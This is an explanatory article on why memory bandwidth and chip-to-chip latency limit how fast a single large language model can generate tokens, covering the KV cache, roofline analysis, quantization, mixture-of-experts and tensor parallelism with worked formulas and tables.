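# Memory bandwidth and latency limits on how fast a single large AI model can think

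## How a language model writes, and what its speed means

A large language model is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It produces text one small piece at a time, and the most capable models do much of their reasoning in that text, working through a problem in writing before they answer. How fast a model can think therefore depends on how fast it can write. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster. The main obstacles to making a single large model think hundreds of times faster than a person are delays in moving numbers, and the speed of the arithmetic matters much less. A chip has to read the model's learned numbers out of memory for every piece of text it produces, and when several chips share the work, they have to exchange partial results.

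### One token after another

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), a programmer's derivation of the fastest speed at which a given chip could run a given model, gives the typical vocabulary size as 50,000 to 250,000. For any text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. An ordinary program then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

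Each run of the network, called a forward pass, goes through a stack of layers. The first layer takes a list of several thousand numbers that represents the current token, multiplies it by large tables of other numbers, and passes a new list to the second layer. This continues through the stack, and the final list is converted into the probabilities for the next token. The numbers in the tables are the weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one forward pass to the next. Within a layer, an attention block mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block, which usually holds most of the weights, works on the current token alone. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which the Beijing company released for anyone to download in July 2026, has 93 layers.

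Layer 2 cannot start until layer 1 has finished. The model also cannot start on token 101 until token 100 exists, because token 100 is part of the input for token 101. If token 100 turns out to be "not" instead of "now", the probabilities for token 101 change. A 93-layer model therefore has to do 93,000 layer computations one after another to write a thousand-token answer. More hardware can make each computation faster, but it cannot run them at the same time unless something guesses the coming tokens in advance, and those guesses can be wrong.

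### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

This dependence applies only to text the model has not yet written. A user's prompt is complete when it arrives, so the model can process its tokens together. Engineers call this phase prefill. The next phase, decoding, produces the response one token at a time. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that prefill often keeps the arithmetic circuits fully busy, whereas decoding leaves them idle while data arrives from memory.

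Measurements of commercial models show roughly how much faster they read than write. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, timed how long several models take to begin an answer. With a prompt of about 850,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took 17.43 seconds, so it read nearly 49,000 tokens per second even with network and queueing delays included. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists Kimi K3's writing speed as 32.9 tokens per second, at which 850,000 tokens would take more than seven hours. The ratio between the two speeds is well over a thousand. It is only a rough figure because the models and machines are different, but the difference between two products could not explain a gap that large.

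For each earlier token, the attention block in each layer needs "keys", which determine how relevant that token is to the current one, and "values", which carry the information to mix in. These vectors never change, so the model can reuse them instead of reprocessing the entire text for each new token, which would make decoding even slower. As Gschwind explains in *AI*, an article for *ACM Queue*, the standard method is to compute the vectors once, during prefill for the prompt and during decoding for each new token, and store them in the KV cache. After prefill, each forward pass has to process only the newest token.

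The cache has a price in memory. Its size in bytes for one request is

2 × L × h × d × n × b,

where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads (parallel attention units that each keep their own keys and values), d the length of each vector, n the number of tokens so far and b the bytes per number. The 2 stands for keys and values. Mistral 7B, a small model with 32 layers, 8 such heads and vectors of length 128, stores about 65,000 numbers for every token, or 130 kilobytes at two bytes each. To write token number 1,000 it must read back some 130 megabytes. For the larger Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate 1.3 gigabytes at a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000, next to 140 gigabytes of weights. The chip reads the cache again for each new token, so a long conversation slows down the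 writing as well as the reading.

### Inside an accelerator

Large models run on AI accelerators, which are chips optimised for multiplying big tables of numbers. The most common are NVIDIA's graphics processors, or GPUs. The B200 is the example here, with figures from Patel and Singh. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point, and the B200 can do about 2,250 trillion of them per second (2,250 trillion FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers.

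The weights and the KV cache sit outside these units, in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is ordinary computer memory (DRAM) built as stacks of up to sixteen thin dies right beside the processor, with a thousand or more connections per stack. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM and can read 8 terabytes per second from it, a rate called the memory bandwidth. At that rate, the chip can read the full contents of its memory only about 42 times a second.

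The processor itself has a very small amount of faster memory, called SRAM. The H100, the GPU generation before the B200, has a main on-chip cache of around 50 megabytes, while the weights of a large model run to hundreds of gigabytes. The weights therefore have to stream through the chip. By the time a forward pass reaches the last layer, later weights have overwritten those of the first, and the chip has to load them all again for the next token. A model that doesn't fit into one chip's memory has to be spread over several, so each chip also has links to its neighbours, which run at 1.8 terabytes per second on the B200.

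Many of the largest models reduce the load by using only a fraction of their weights at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block is divided into many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small "router" network picks a few of them for each token. According to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 experts, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, less than 4 percent, are active for a given token. This reduces the arithmetic and the amount of data read from memory, but all the experts have to stay in memory, as Patel and Singh note, because the next token may use different ones. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, more than fourteen B200s can hold. Ma and Patterson count mixture-of-experts designs among the trends that make decoding harder because they require more memory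 and more traffic between chips.

### One stream and many

"Tokens per second" can refer to the speed of a single stream of output or to the total across all streams, called throughput. If a data centre serves 1,000 requests at once, each at 50 tokens per second, its throughput is 50,000 tokens per second, but each user still sees only 50. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calls the speed of a single stream serial speed. A claim that AI thinks faster than people is about serial speed, while throughput helps determine how many such thinkers a given amount of hardware can support.

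A chip's total throughput can rise while each user's stream slows down. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, ran a small model of 1.7 billion weights on one NVIDIA B300, a close relative of the B200, and varied the number of users. With one user, the chip produced 445 tokens per second, with a new token every 2.15 milliseconds. With sixteen users, total throughput rose more than fivefold to 2,346 tokens per second, but each user waited 6.35 milliseconds per token, about three times as long.

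The two authors are designing a chip to compete with the B300, and they ran the serving software without tuning it. They estimate that careful tuning would roughly halve the gap between the B300 and their design, so the absolute speeds are probably low. But NVIDIA's own documentation also describes the pattern they found, in which running more requests at the same time raises the total speed and lowers each user's speed.

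### Why slow writing is slow thinking

Fifty tokens per second is around 2,250 words a minute, several times faster than anyone reads. There would be little reason to want more speed if models only wrote replies for people to read. But since OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024, developers have trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and the user may see little or none of it. Ma and Patterson say this step greatly lengthens the wait.

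*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, averaged between 54,000 and 68,000 output tokens per problem on a set of hard mathematical problems. At 50 tokens per second, one attempt takes 18 to 23 minutes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote only 20,000 to 27,000 tokens on the same problems, so the length depends on how a developer trained the model as well as on the problem. Even with outputs this long, correct solutions were rare on all but the easiest level.

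Still, writing out its reasoning helps a model answer correctly. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on simple puzzles of growing size, such as whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. Without reasoning, the model's accuracy soon fell to that of a coin toss. When it could reason, it was nearly perfect at every size, and the number of tokens it wrote grew roughly in proportion to the puzzle's size. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The two groups also differ in their training, so the extra tokens may not account for the whole difference. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that without writing out any reasoning,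 GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes.

Running a thousand streams at once and combining their results can make up for low serial speed, but only on some problems. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Many blanks in an easy puzzle can be filled in independently, so more streams finish it sooner. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on the others, and extra streams must wait until the previous step is complete.

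Their formal version uses circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. A problem counts as parallel if a circuit of reasonable width can solve it in a number of successive steps that grows very slowly with the size of the input (as a power of its logarithm). Otherwise the problem is inherently serial. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers regardless of problem size, which places it among the shallowest circuits, and making the model wider does not change that. Writing adds depth, because the results so far pass through all the layers again for each new token. *Let Me Think!* (2025) proves a related result for questions about which points in a network are connected. Under a standard but unproved assumption of complexity theory, a majority vote among a very large number of short chains of reasoning does hardly better than guessing, whereas a single long chain can solve the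 problem.

These theorems have limits, some of which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that some efficiently solvable problems are inherently serial, which is widely believed but unproved. They also concern the worst case, so a parallel method may solve most instances that come up in practice, and an approximate answer may be good enough. The claim that mathematical question answering is inherently serial is a hypothesis, not a theorem. Much useful work is also easy to divide, as when a thousand streams search a thousand files. But when 60,000 tokens of reasoning depend on one another, generating them at 50 tokens per second takes twenty minutes, and running more streams in the data centre does not shorten that time.

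## Why reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from HBM and calculate with them. Erdil begins with the simplest case, in which one chip holds the whole model, uses every weight for every token and has little earlier text to look back on. The time per token is then

time per token = max( p × N / B , 2 × N × b / C ),

where N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together in one forward pass) and C the chip's arithmetic speed in FLOP/s. The reading takes p × N / B. The arithmetic takes 2 × N × b / C, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every request. Only the larger of the two times counts, since the chip can calculate with some weights while the next ones arrive.

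Take a model of 70 billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, running for one user on NVIDIA's H100. The weights come to 140 gigabytes and the H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so the reading takes about 42 milliseconds. The arithmetic comes to 140 billion FLOP, which the H100 can do in 0.14 milliseconds at its peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s. The reading takes nearly 300 times as long. At best the chip writes 24 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Ten times as many arithmetic units would not make it write any faster. (The example ignores the fact that an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so that in practice at least two would have to share this model.)

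Small models on older chips show the same imbalance. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion weights running on an A100, the generation before the H100. Reading the model's 14 gigabytes of weights takes about 7 milliseconds, which limits it to about 145 tokens per second, while the arithmetic alone would allow on the order of 10,000.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

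Engineers describe this imbalance with a ratio called arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP a program performs for each byte it reads. When a model writes for one user, the chip reads two bytes for each 16-bit weight and does two FLOP with it, so the intensity is 1. The H100 could do 296 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte (990 trillion FLOP per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second). Only a program with at least that intensity can keep the chip's arithmetic units busy.

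The roofline model turns this into a formula for the speed a program can reach:

attainable FLOP/s = min( C , B × I ),

where I is the intensity. Plotted against intensity, the attainable speed first climbs in proportion to the memory bandwidth and then runs flat at the chip's arithmetic peak, like the outline of a roof. Decoding for one user sits near the bottom of the slope. On the H100 it can reach 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one percent of the peak.

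Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip uses each weight it loads for all 1,000, so the arithmetic intensity is close to 1,000. This is why models process prompts much faster than they generate text. Batching raises the intensity of decoding in the same way, because each load of the weights serves every request in the batch. On the H100, arithmetic becomes the limit only at a batch size of about 300.

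Ordinary computers have the same problem in a milder form. *LLM inference speed of light* gives a ratio of 40 FLOP per byte for a desktop processor, AMD's Ryzen 7950X, and 82 for a gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 4090. More detailed models of large systems also show that arithmetic hardly matters at small batch sizes. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from NVIDIA's research division, calculated that decoding for a few users uses at most 1 percent of a chip's capacity for matrix arithmetic. *FLINT* (2026), a proposal to add fast flash memory to AI chips, gives figures for models spread over just enough chips to hold them, with a context of 128,000 tokens. Arithmetic takes between 0.1 and 1.9 percent of the time per token with one to four requests at a time, and 5.9 percent with 64.

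### The KV cache adds to the reading

The formula so far leaves out the KV cache. If W is the size of the weights in bytes and K the size of the cache, the minimum time for one user becomes (W + K) / B.

For a very large model serving one user, the KV cache adds little to the data that must be read. Davies and colleagues calculate that Llama 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models, has a KV cache of 15.75 gigabytes at a context of 64,000 tokens, with one byte per number. The weights take about 405 gigabytes at the same precision, so the cache adds only about 4 percent. Batching lets many users share each read of the weights, but each user has a separate cache that must also be read. With 32 such users, the caches total 504 gigabytes, more than the weights.

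The cache matters more when the model is smaller or its weights take fewer bits. At a context of 128,000 tokens, reading Llama 3 70B's 42.9-gigabyte cache lowers the maximum speed the H100's bandwidth allows from 24 tokens per second to 18. With 4-bit weights, which total 35 gigabytes, the cache makes up more than half of the data read, and the maximum falls from 96 tokens per second to 43.

These figures would be worse if most developers had not changed the attention block so that heads share keys and values. In Llama 3 70B, the 64 attention heads are split into groups of eight that each share one set, which makes the cache eight times smaller. Cohere's Command-R, a 35-billion-weight model from 2024, has no such sharing. *LLM inference speed of light* calculates that at the full context of 200,000 tokens, Command-R would have to read 260 gigabytes of cache for each new token, compared with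 70 gigabytes of weights.

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and compressed the keys and values into a single short vector per token and layer. According to Erdil, DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 kilobytes per token, compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2, a conventional model. The compression requires so much extra arithmetic that on a busy server, the arithmetic of attention can become the bottleneck at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. A server handling a single user has spare arithmetic capacity, so the compression is worthwhile.

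### Reading fewer bytes

Since the time per token is proportional to the bytes read, a developer can speed up a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantization rounds each weight to one of a few levels, usually with a scale factor that a group of weights shares. Patel and Singh report that one common method, GPTQ, can reduce weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. At 8 bits, the 70-billion-weight model shrinks to 70 gigabytes and its maximum speed on the H100 doubles to 48 tokens per second, and at 4 bits that speed doubles again.

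Good software can achieve most of this gain. *LLM inference speed of light* reports that a hand-written program running Mistral 7B on an RTX 4090 took 15.4 milliseconds per token with 16-bit weights and 7.8 with 8-bit weights, where the theoretical minimums are 14.1 and 7.0. The popular program llama.cpp gained less, reaching 82 percent of the possible speed at 16 bits, 71 percent at about 8 bits and 58 percent at about 4 bits. Cutting the bytes by a factor of 3.6 therefore made it only 2.6 times faster.

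A mixture-of-experts model also reduces the reading, because it uses only some of its weights, called the active weights, for each token. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion weights, of which 12.9 billion are active. At 16 bits per weight, a B200 would take 11.7 milliseconds to read them all but takes only 3.2 milliseconds to read the active ones, so the maximum speed rises from 86 tokens per second to 310.

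This saving shrinks as more users share the chip, because their tokens call on different experts. If the router picks experts at random, the expected share of the experts that a forward pass has to read is

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b,

where s is the total number of experts divided by the number active per token. Erdil derives this formula and notes that it would need changes for models such as DeepSeek-V3, which also have "shared experts" that work on every token. Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 experts, so s is 56. One request needs less than 2 percent of the experts, 16 requests need about 25 percent and 64 need 68 percent. A mixture-of-experts model is therefore at its fastest, compared with a conventional model of the same size, when it serves a single user. Not every analysis gives it credit for this. Davies and colleagues count all of DeepSeek-V3's weights as read on every pass, even for one user, so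 their speeds for that model are probably too low.

Patel and Singh applied the simplest form of the bound, bandwidth divided by the size of the weights, to a range of chips. These are some of the ceilings they give, in tokens per second for a single user:

| Chip | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 70 billion weights, 16-bit | 70 billion weights, 4-bit | 8 billion weights, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
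| AWS Trainium2 | 2.9 | 21 | 83 | 725 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 3.35 | 24 | 96 | 838 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 4.8 | 34 | 137 | 1,200 |
| AMD MI300X | 5.3 | 38 | 151 | 1,325 |
| Google TPU v7 | 7.37 | 53 | 211 | 1,843 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 8.0 | 57 | 229 | 2,000 |
| Flagship phone | 0.077 | does not fit | does not fit | 19 |

The Trainium2 and the H100 have too little memory to hold the 16-bit model, so their entries in that column only show what the bandwidth of one chip would allow. Even with the KV cache and all overhead left out of the table, none of these chips could generate more than 57 tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 increases speed about as much as going from the A100 of 2020 to the B200, which has about four times the bandwidth.

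### How close real chips come

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested the bound on Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 7 to 8 billion weights each. The tests used four NVIDIA GPUs, ranging from the L4, with a bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second, to the H100. Each run had one user, 16-bit weights and a context of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. The models ran in PyTorch, the most common software library for neural networks. After five warm-up tokens, Chen timed the next thirty and compared their median time with the bound, (W + K) / B. Four of the 48 combinations of model, GPU and context length ran out of memory.

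With Qwen and the shortest context, the L4 took 63 milliseconds per token. The minimum its bandwidth allows is 51, so it used 81 percent of its peak bandwidth. The L40S used 72 percent, the A100 31 percent and the H100 27 percent. The H100 took 17 milliseconds per token, compared with a minimum of 4.6. It has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but generated tokens less than four times as fast.

Chen's explanation is the time it takes to launch kernels. A kernel is a small program that the GPU runs for one step, such as a single matrix multiplication, and one forward pass of Qwen takes about 280 of them. The computer's main processor has to start each one, which takes the same time however fast the GPU's memory is. On the L4, each kernel runs long enough for the processor to start the next one before it finishes, but on the H100 kernels finish so soon that the GPU has to wait.

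Chen tried to fix this with CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records the whole sequence of kernels once and then replays it with one command. The kernels stay the same, so any speed-up must come from how they are launched. He decided beforehand that a speed-up below about 1.15 on the H100, or above about 1.15 on the L4, would refute his explanation. Over ten fresh sessions on the H100, the average time per token fell from 14.8 milliseconds to 11.8, a speed-up of 1.26. On the L4 the speed-up was only 1.03.

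Launch costs account for only part of the gap. In these sessions, the H100 without CUDA Graphs took about 10 milliseconds per token longer than the bound, and using CUDA Graphs removed 3 of them. Even with them, the chip used less than 40 percent of its bandwidth. Chen concludes that launch overhead is the binding constraint on the H100 for such models, but about 7 milliseconds remain unexplained in his experiment.

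Software probably accounts for part of the rest. The hand-written program that came within 10 percent of the bound on an RTX 4090 also ran Mixtral on an H100, where it reached about 75 percent of the possible speed. Its programmer says that large GPUs are harder to saturate than small ones, and that bigger conventional models such as Llama 70B come closer to the peak. So 27 percent is typical of a small model on general-purpose software, and the H100 can do much better. In the talk *Inference Arithmetic*, Finn, an engineer at a company that sells access to language models, says real systems run Llama 70B at 20 to 50 percent of their theoretical throughput. That range is for many users at once, and Finn attributes the shortfall to communication between chips and imperfect scheduling as well as the kernels.

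Kernel launch delays slow small models on fast chips the most, because each kernel has so little to read. The table's ceiling of 2,000 tokens per second for an 8-billion-weight model on a B200 allows half a millisecond per token. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 320 kernels per forward pass in Chen's set-up, and Erdil puts the delay of launching one at around 4 microseconds. If the kernels were launched one after another, the launches alone would take 1.3 milliseconds, and the model could not exceed 800 tokens per second however fast the memory was. Engineers can merge kernels or replay them as Chen did, but without such work models cannot reach the highest ceilings in the table.

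Chen's measurements also show that long contexts can slow a model more than the bound predicts. When he raised Mistral 7B's context on the L4 from 2,048 tokens to 16,384, the bytes to read grew by 13 percent, but the time per token more than doubled, from 67 milliseconds to 157. He suggests that on a chip as weak as the L4, the arithmetic of attention is no longer negligible at such lengths.

The speed-up from quantization also depends on the software. On the L4, where bandwidth is the limit, 4-bit weights should make Qwen almost four times as fast. Chen tested this with three programs. Bitsandbytes, which turns the weights back into 16-bit numbers before multiplying, cut the time per token only from 62.3 milliseconds to 59.4. AutoAWQ, whose kernels were tuned for an older type of GPU, cut it to 45.2. ExLlamaV2, whose kernels were made for the L4's generation, cut it to 17.4, which is 3.6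 times as fast as with 16-bit weights. The H100 was somewhat faster, at 11.8 milliseconds with 16-bit weights, but it cost more than ten times as much per hour to rent.

Memory bandwidth thus sets an upper limit on speed, and the faster the memory, the harder it is for software to reach that limit. To estimate what a well-run system can do, Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 75 percent of its peak bandwidth, which matches the best of these measurements. At that rate, the 70-billion-weight model would generate 18 tokens per second instead of 24.

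### Memory bandwidth from one chip to the next

Patel and Singh calculate that between the A100 and the B200 NVIDIA raised arithmetic speed about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold. Their specifications for each chip give a more detailed picture. The last two columns follow from the others by division:

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | FLOP per byte | Time to read the whole memory |
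|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 2.04 | 80 | 153 | 39 ms |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 3.35 | 80 | 296 | 24 ms |
| H200 (2024) | 990 | 4.8 | 141 | 206 | 29 ms |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8.0 | 192 | 281 | 24 ms |

The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth widened almost entirely in one step, from the A100 to the H100. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but better memory, and from the H100 to the B200 arithmetic speed and bandwidth grew at about the same rate. The gap has stopped growing, at least for 16-bit numbers, but it is still so wide that arithmetic speed is far from limiting decoding for one user.

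Memory capacity has grown along with bandwidth, and developers tend to use the space for larger models. A conventional model that fills the memory of an H100 or a B200 can generate at most about 42 tokens per second. Faster memory speeds up a model of a given size, but the largest model that fits on a chip runs no faster than it did in 2022.

Bandwidth is hard to raise because the number of connections, the wiring and the heat all limit how much data can cross from the memory to the processor at once, as Patel and Singh point out. HBM4, the newest generation of memory, doubles the width of the connection to 2,048 bits per stack. Davies and colleagues modelled a hypothetical HBM4 chip that holds 192 gigabytes and reads 18 terabytes per second, more than twice the B200's bandwidth. On this chip, the 70-billion-weight model could write up to 129 tokens per second at 16 bits, and a model that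 filled the memory could write up to 94.

The same 70-billion-weight model, with 16-bit weights, would need 140 terabytes per second of bandwidth to write 1,000 tokens per second, nearly eight times what that assumed chip has. Eighteen B200s could supply that bandwidth together if they all read their own shares of the weights at the same time and lost little time exchanging results.

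## Splitting a model across chips, and the delay each exchange adds

The simplest way to split a model across several chips is to give each chip a block of whole layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. With Llama 3 70B on two chips, one would hold layers 1 to 40 and the other layers 41 to 80. This lets a large model fit into memory, but it does not speed up a single stream. The second chip cannot start on a token until the first has sent its result, and the first cannot start on the next token until the second has finished, because each token depends on the one before it. One chip is always idle, so a token takes as long as it would on a single chip with enough memory, plus a short delay for the transfer.

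A pipeline is useful when many requests arrive, since the first chip can work on one request while the second works on another. Even then, Erdil sees little reason to use a pipeline on NVIDIA's chips. If there is enough memory for each copy, a provider can instead run several copies of the model that do not have to communicate. In a system that writes more than about 42 tokens per second, each H100 reads less than its full memory on every pass, so capacity is no longer the limit. Pipelines matter more for chips with very little memory, such as those made by Groq.

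To generate a single stream of text faster, several chips have to work on the same layer at the same time, so that each chip reads only part of the layer's weights. This is called tensor parallelism, and it requires the chips to exchange results several times in every layer.

### How chips share a layer

The feed-forward block of Llama 3 70B expands a list of 8,192 numbers to 28,672 intermediate numbers, then reduces these to 8,192 again. Suppose eight chips share the work. Each has a copy of the input list and an eighth of the first-step weights, so it can compute 3,584 of the intermediate numbers without data from the others. It also holds the second-step weights that multiply those 3,584 numbers. But each number in the final list is a sum of 28,672 products, and each chip has only 3,584 of them. Each chip therefore produces a full-length list of partial sums, and the eight lists must be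 added together to get the correct result.

Adding up the lists and giving every chip the total is called an all-reduce. The attention block's 64 heads divide into eight per chip, and each chip stores the keys and values for its own heads, so the chips also split the work of reading the KV cache. The block's last step again leaves each chip with partial sums, so attention needs an all-reduce too. That makes two all-reduces per layer and 160 per token.

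In a common form of all-reduce, the chips form a ring. With eight chips, each cuts its list into eight pieces. Every chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that piece and passes the sum on. After seven steps, each chip holds the finished total for one piece. The chips then pass the finished pieces around the ring, and after seven more steps all of them have the whole summed list. A ring of R chips needs 2 × (R − 1) steps.

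A list of 8,192 numbers takes up 16 kilobytes at two bytes each, and an H100 can receive 450 gigabytes per second from its neighbours, so transferring the list would take less than 0.04 microseconds. Each step takes much longer because it has a fixed delay, called synchronization latency, however little data the chips send. Erdil puts this delay at about 1 microsecond, using NVIDIA's figures for the fastest setting of NCCL, the company's standard library for exchanges between GPUs. With 14 steps per exchange and 160 exchanges per token, the delays add up to 2.2 milliseconds. Each H100 takes about 5.2 milliseconds to read its eighth of the 16-bit weights, so by this estimate the exchanges make up 30 percent of the combined time.

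When NVIDIA engineers ran Google's Gemma 2 on a server with eight H100s, all-reduces of about 30 kilobytes each took a similar share of the decoding time, roughly 23 percent.

The chips cannot easily do other work during an all-reduce, because the next step needs the total. Programmers can split the all-reduce into smaller parts, so that the chips start calculating with the first part while the rest is still arriving. This works in training, where each exchange carries a lot of data. Erdil points out that in decoding, every part would add the fixed delay again.

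Exchanges also add more than their own delay when some participants are late. Li and Lu (2026), in *Weight Placement Is Not Enough*, measured this on two Intel servers, each with four groups of processor cores that have their own memory. They split small language models among the four groups as described above, with two exchanges per layer. Even with every weight stored next to the core that needed it, the cores spent 20 to 48 percent of the time per token waiting. The exchanges themselves accounted for only 1 to 12 percent. Most of the waiting was for the slowest core, although all cores in a group had equal shares of the work, and Li and Lu do not know why some finished later. GPUs may run more evenly than these processors, but a formula that counts only the fixed delay will tend to underestimate the time per token.

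The same experiments show that waiting takes up a larger share of the time when there is less data to read. When Li and Lu switched an 8-billion-weight Llama model on the newer server from a roughly 4-bit format to a 2-bit format, the share of time spent waiting rose from 22 to 34 percent.

### The fastest number of chips

Adding chips shortens the reading and lengthens the exchanges, so at some group size the model is at its fastest. Erdil calculates that size for one short-context stream from a conventional model:

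time per token = L × r × 2t × (√G − 1) + W / (G × B),

where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, t the delay of one step between neighbouring chips, G the number of chips, W the size of the weights in bytes and B the bandwidth of each chip. The second term is the reading time from the single-chip formula, divided among G chips.

The square root comes from cutting each table of weights into a grid, along both its rows and its columns, which works better when there are many chips. Each exchange then involves only the √G chips along one side of the grid, but every multiplication in the layer needs its own exchange, so there are four instead of two. One comes after the queries, keys and values are computed, one after the last step of attention, and one after each of the two steps of the feed-forward block. For 26 chips, this takes about 33 steps per layer, whereas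 two exchanges around a ring of 26 would take 100.

To find the minimum, let a = L × r × t, and let M = W / B, the time one chip would need to read all the weights. The time per token is then 2a(√G − 1) + M/G. Its derivative with respect to G is a/√G − M/G², which is zero when

G = (M / a)^(2/3).

Putting this value back into the formula gives

minimum time per token = 3 × a^(2/3) × M^(1/3) − 2a.

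Llama 3 70B has 80 layers. With four exchanges per layer and 1 microsecond per step, a is 0.32 milliseconds. At 16 bits M is about 42 milliseconds on an H100, so M / a is a little over 130 and the best group has 26 chips. Erdil gives the maximum speed as 234 tokens per second, about ten times what one chip's bandwidth would allow. The formula gives these values for other group sizes, with speeds rounded to the nearest 5:

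| Number of H100s | Reading (ms) | Exchanges (ms) | Total (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 90 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 155 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 220 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 235 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 195 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 100 |

Going from 16 chips to 26 adds only about 7 percent to the speed, and with 256 chips the model is slower than with eight. The last row understates the speed, because a very large group would switch from rings to a tree-shaped network, in which the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of chips. But the reading time at 64 chips is already so short that shortening it further would add little speed.

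Erdil's results for other models, again with 16-bit weights on H100s, are these:

| Model | Best number of H100s | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM 540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 (according to a leaked design) | 173 | 56 |

These are upper limits, because the formula ignores the KV cache and the time software takes to start an exchange, and in practice the number of chips has to divide the model's tables of weights evenly. The limits could be higher if each chip loaded weights for the next layer into its on-chip cache during an exchange, which Erdil leaves out. A layer of a 70-billion-weight model is about 1.75 gigabytes, which 35 H100s could hold in their 50-megabyte caches. Perfect overlap between reading and exchanging would cut the time per token by at most half.

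### What makes a large model faster

Without the exchange delay, a provider could speed up a model indefinitely by adding chips. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calculated in 2022 that using eight times as many chips, each half as efficiently, should make a model four times as fast, and that this step can be repeated. Nobody sells models at the speeds this implies because, as Erdil explains, each exchange takes longer as the group of chips grows.

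For large models the term 2a is small, and the minimum time per token is roughly proportional to

(L × r × t)^(2/3) × (W / B)^(1/3).

Reducing delay therefore helps more than adding bandwidth. Halving the delay per step cuts the time per token by 37 percent, while doubling the memory bandwidth cuts it by only 21 percent. The H100 has 1.64 times the bandwidth of the A100, but in Erdil's more detailed model this raises the maximum speed of Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights only from 132 to 152 tokens per second. Groq's chips have about 24 times the H100's bandwidth because they keep the weights in on-chip memory. In 2024 they served models two to three times as fast as the quickest provider using NVIDIA chips, roughly in line with the 2.9 times expected if speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth.

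Quantization also helps less than it does on a single chip. When a model is split across the number of chips that runs it fastest, halving the bits per weight makes it about 26 percent faster instead of twice as fast. Part of the benefit is that the provider needs fewer chips to reach the top speed.

Doubling the number of layers in a model raises its minimum time more than doubling their width. The number of weights is proportional to the number of layers and to the square of their width. Twice as many layers means twice as many exchanges and twice as many weights to read, so the minimum time doubles. Doubling the width quadruples the number of weights but adds no exchanges, and the minimum time rises by only 59 percent. For a given number of weights, the fastest model is therefore shallow and wide.

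Developers can also rearrange a layer so that it needs fewer exchanges. In Google's PaLM models, the attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel on the layer's input instead of one after the other, which can reduce the exchanges from four to two. If Llama 3 70B had this design, its maximum speed by Erdil's formula would rise from 234 tokens per second to about 360.

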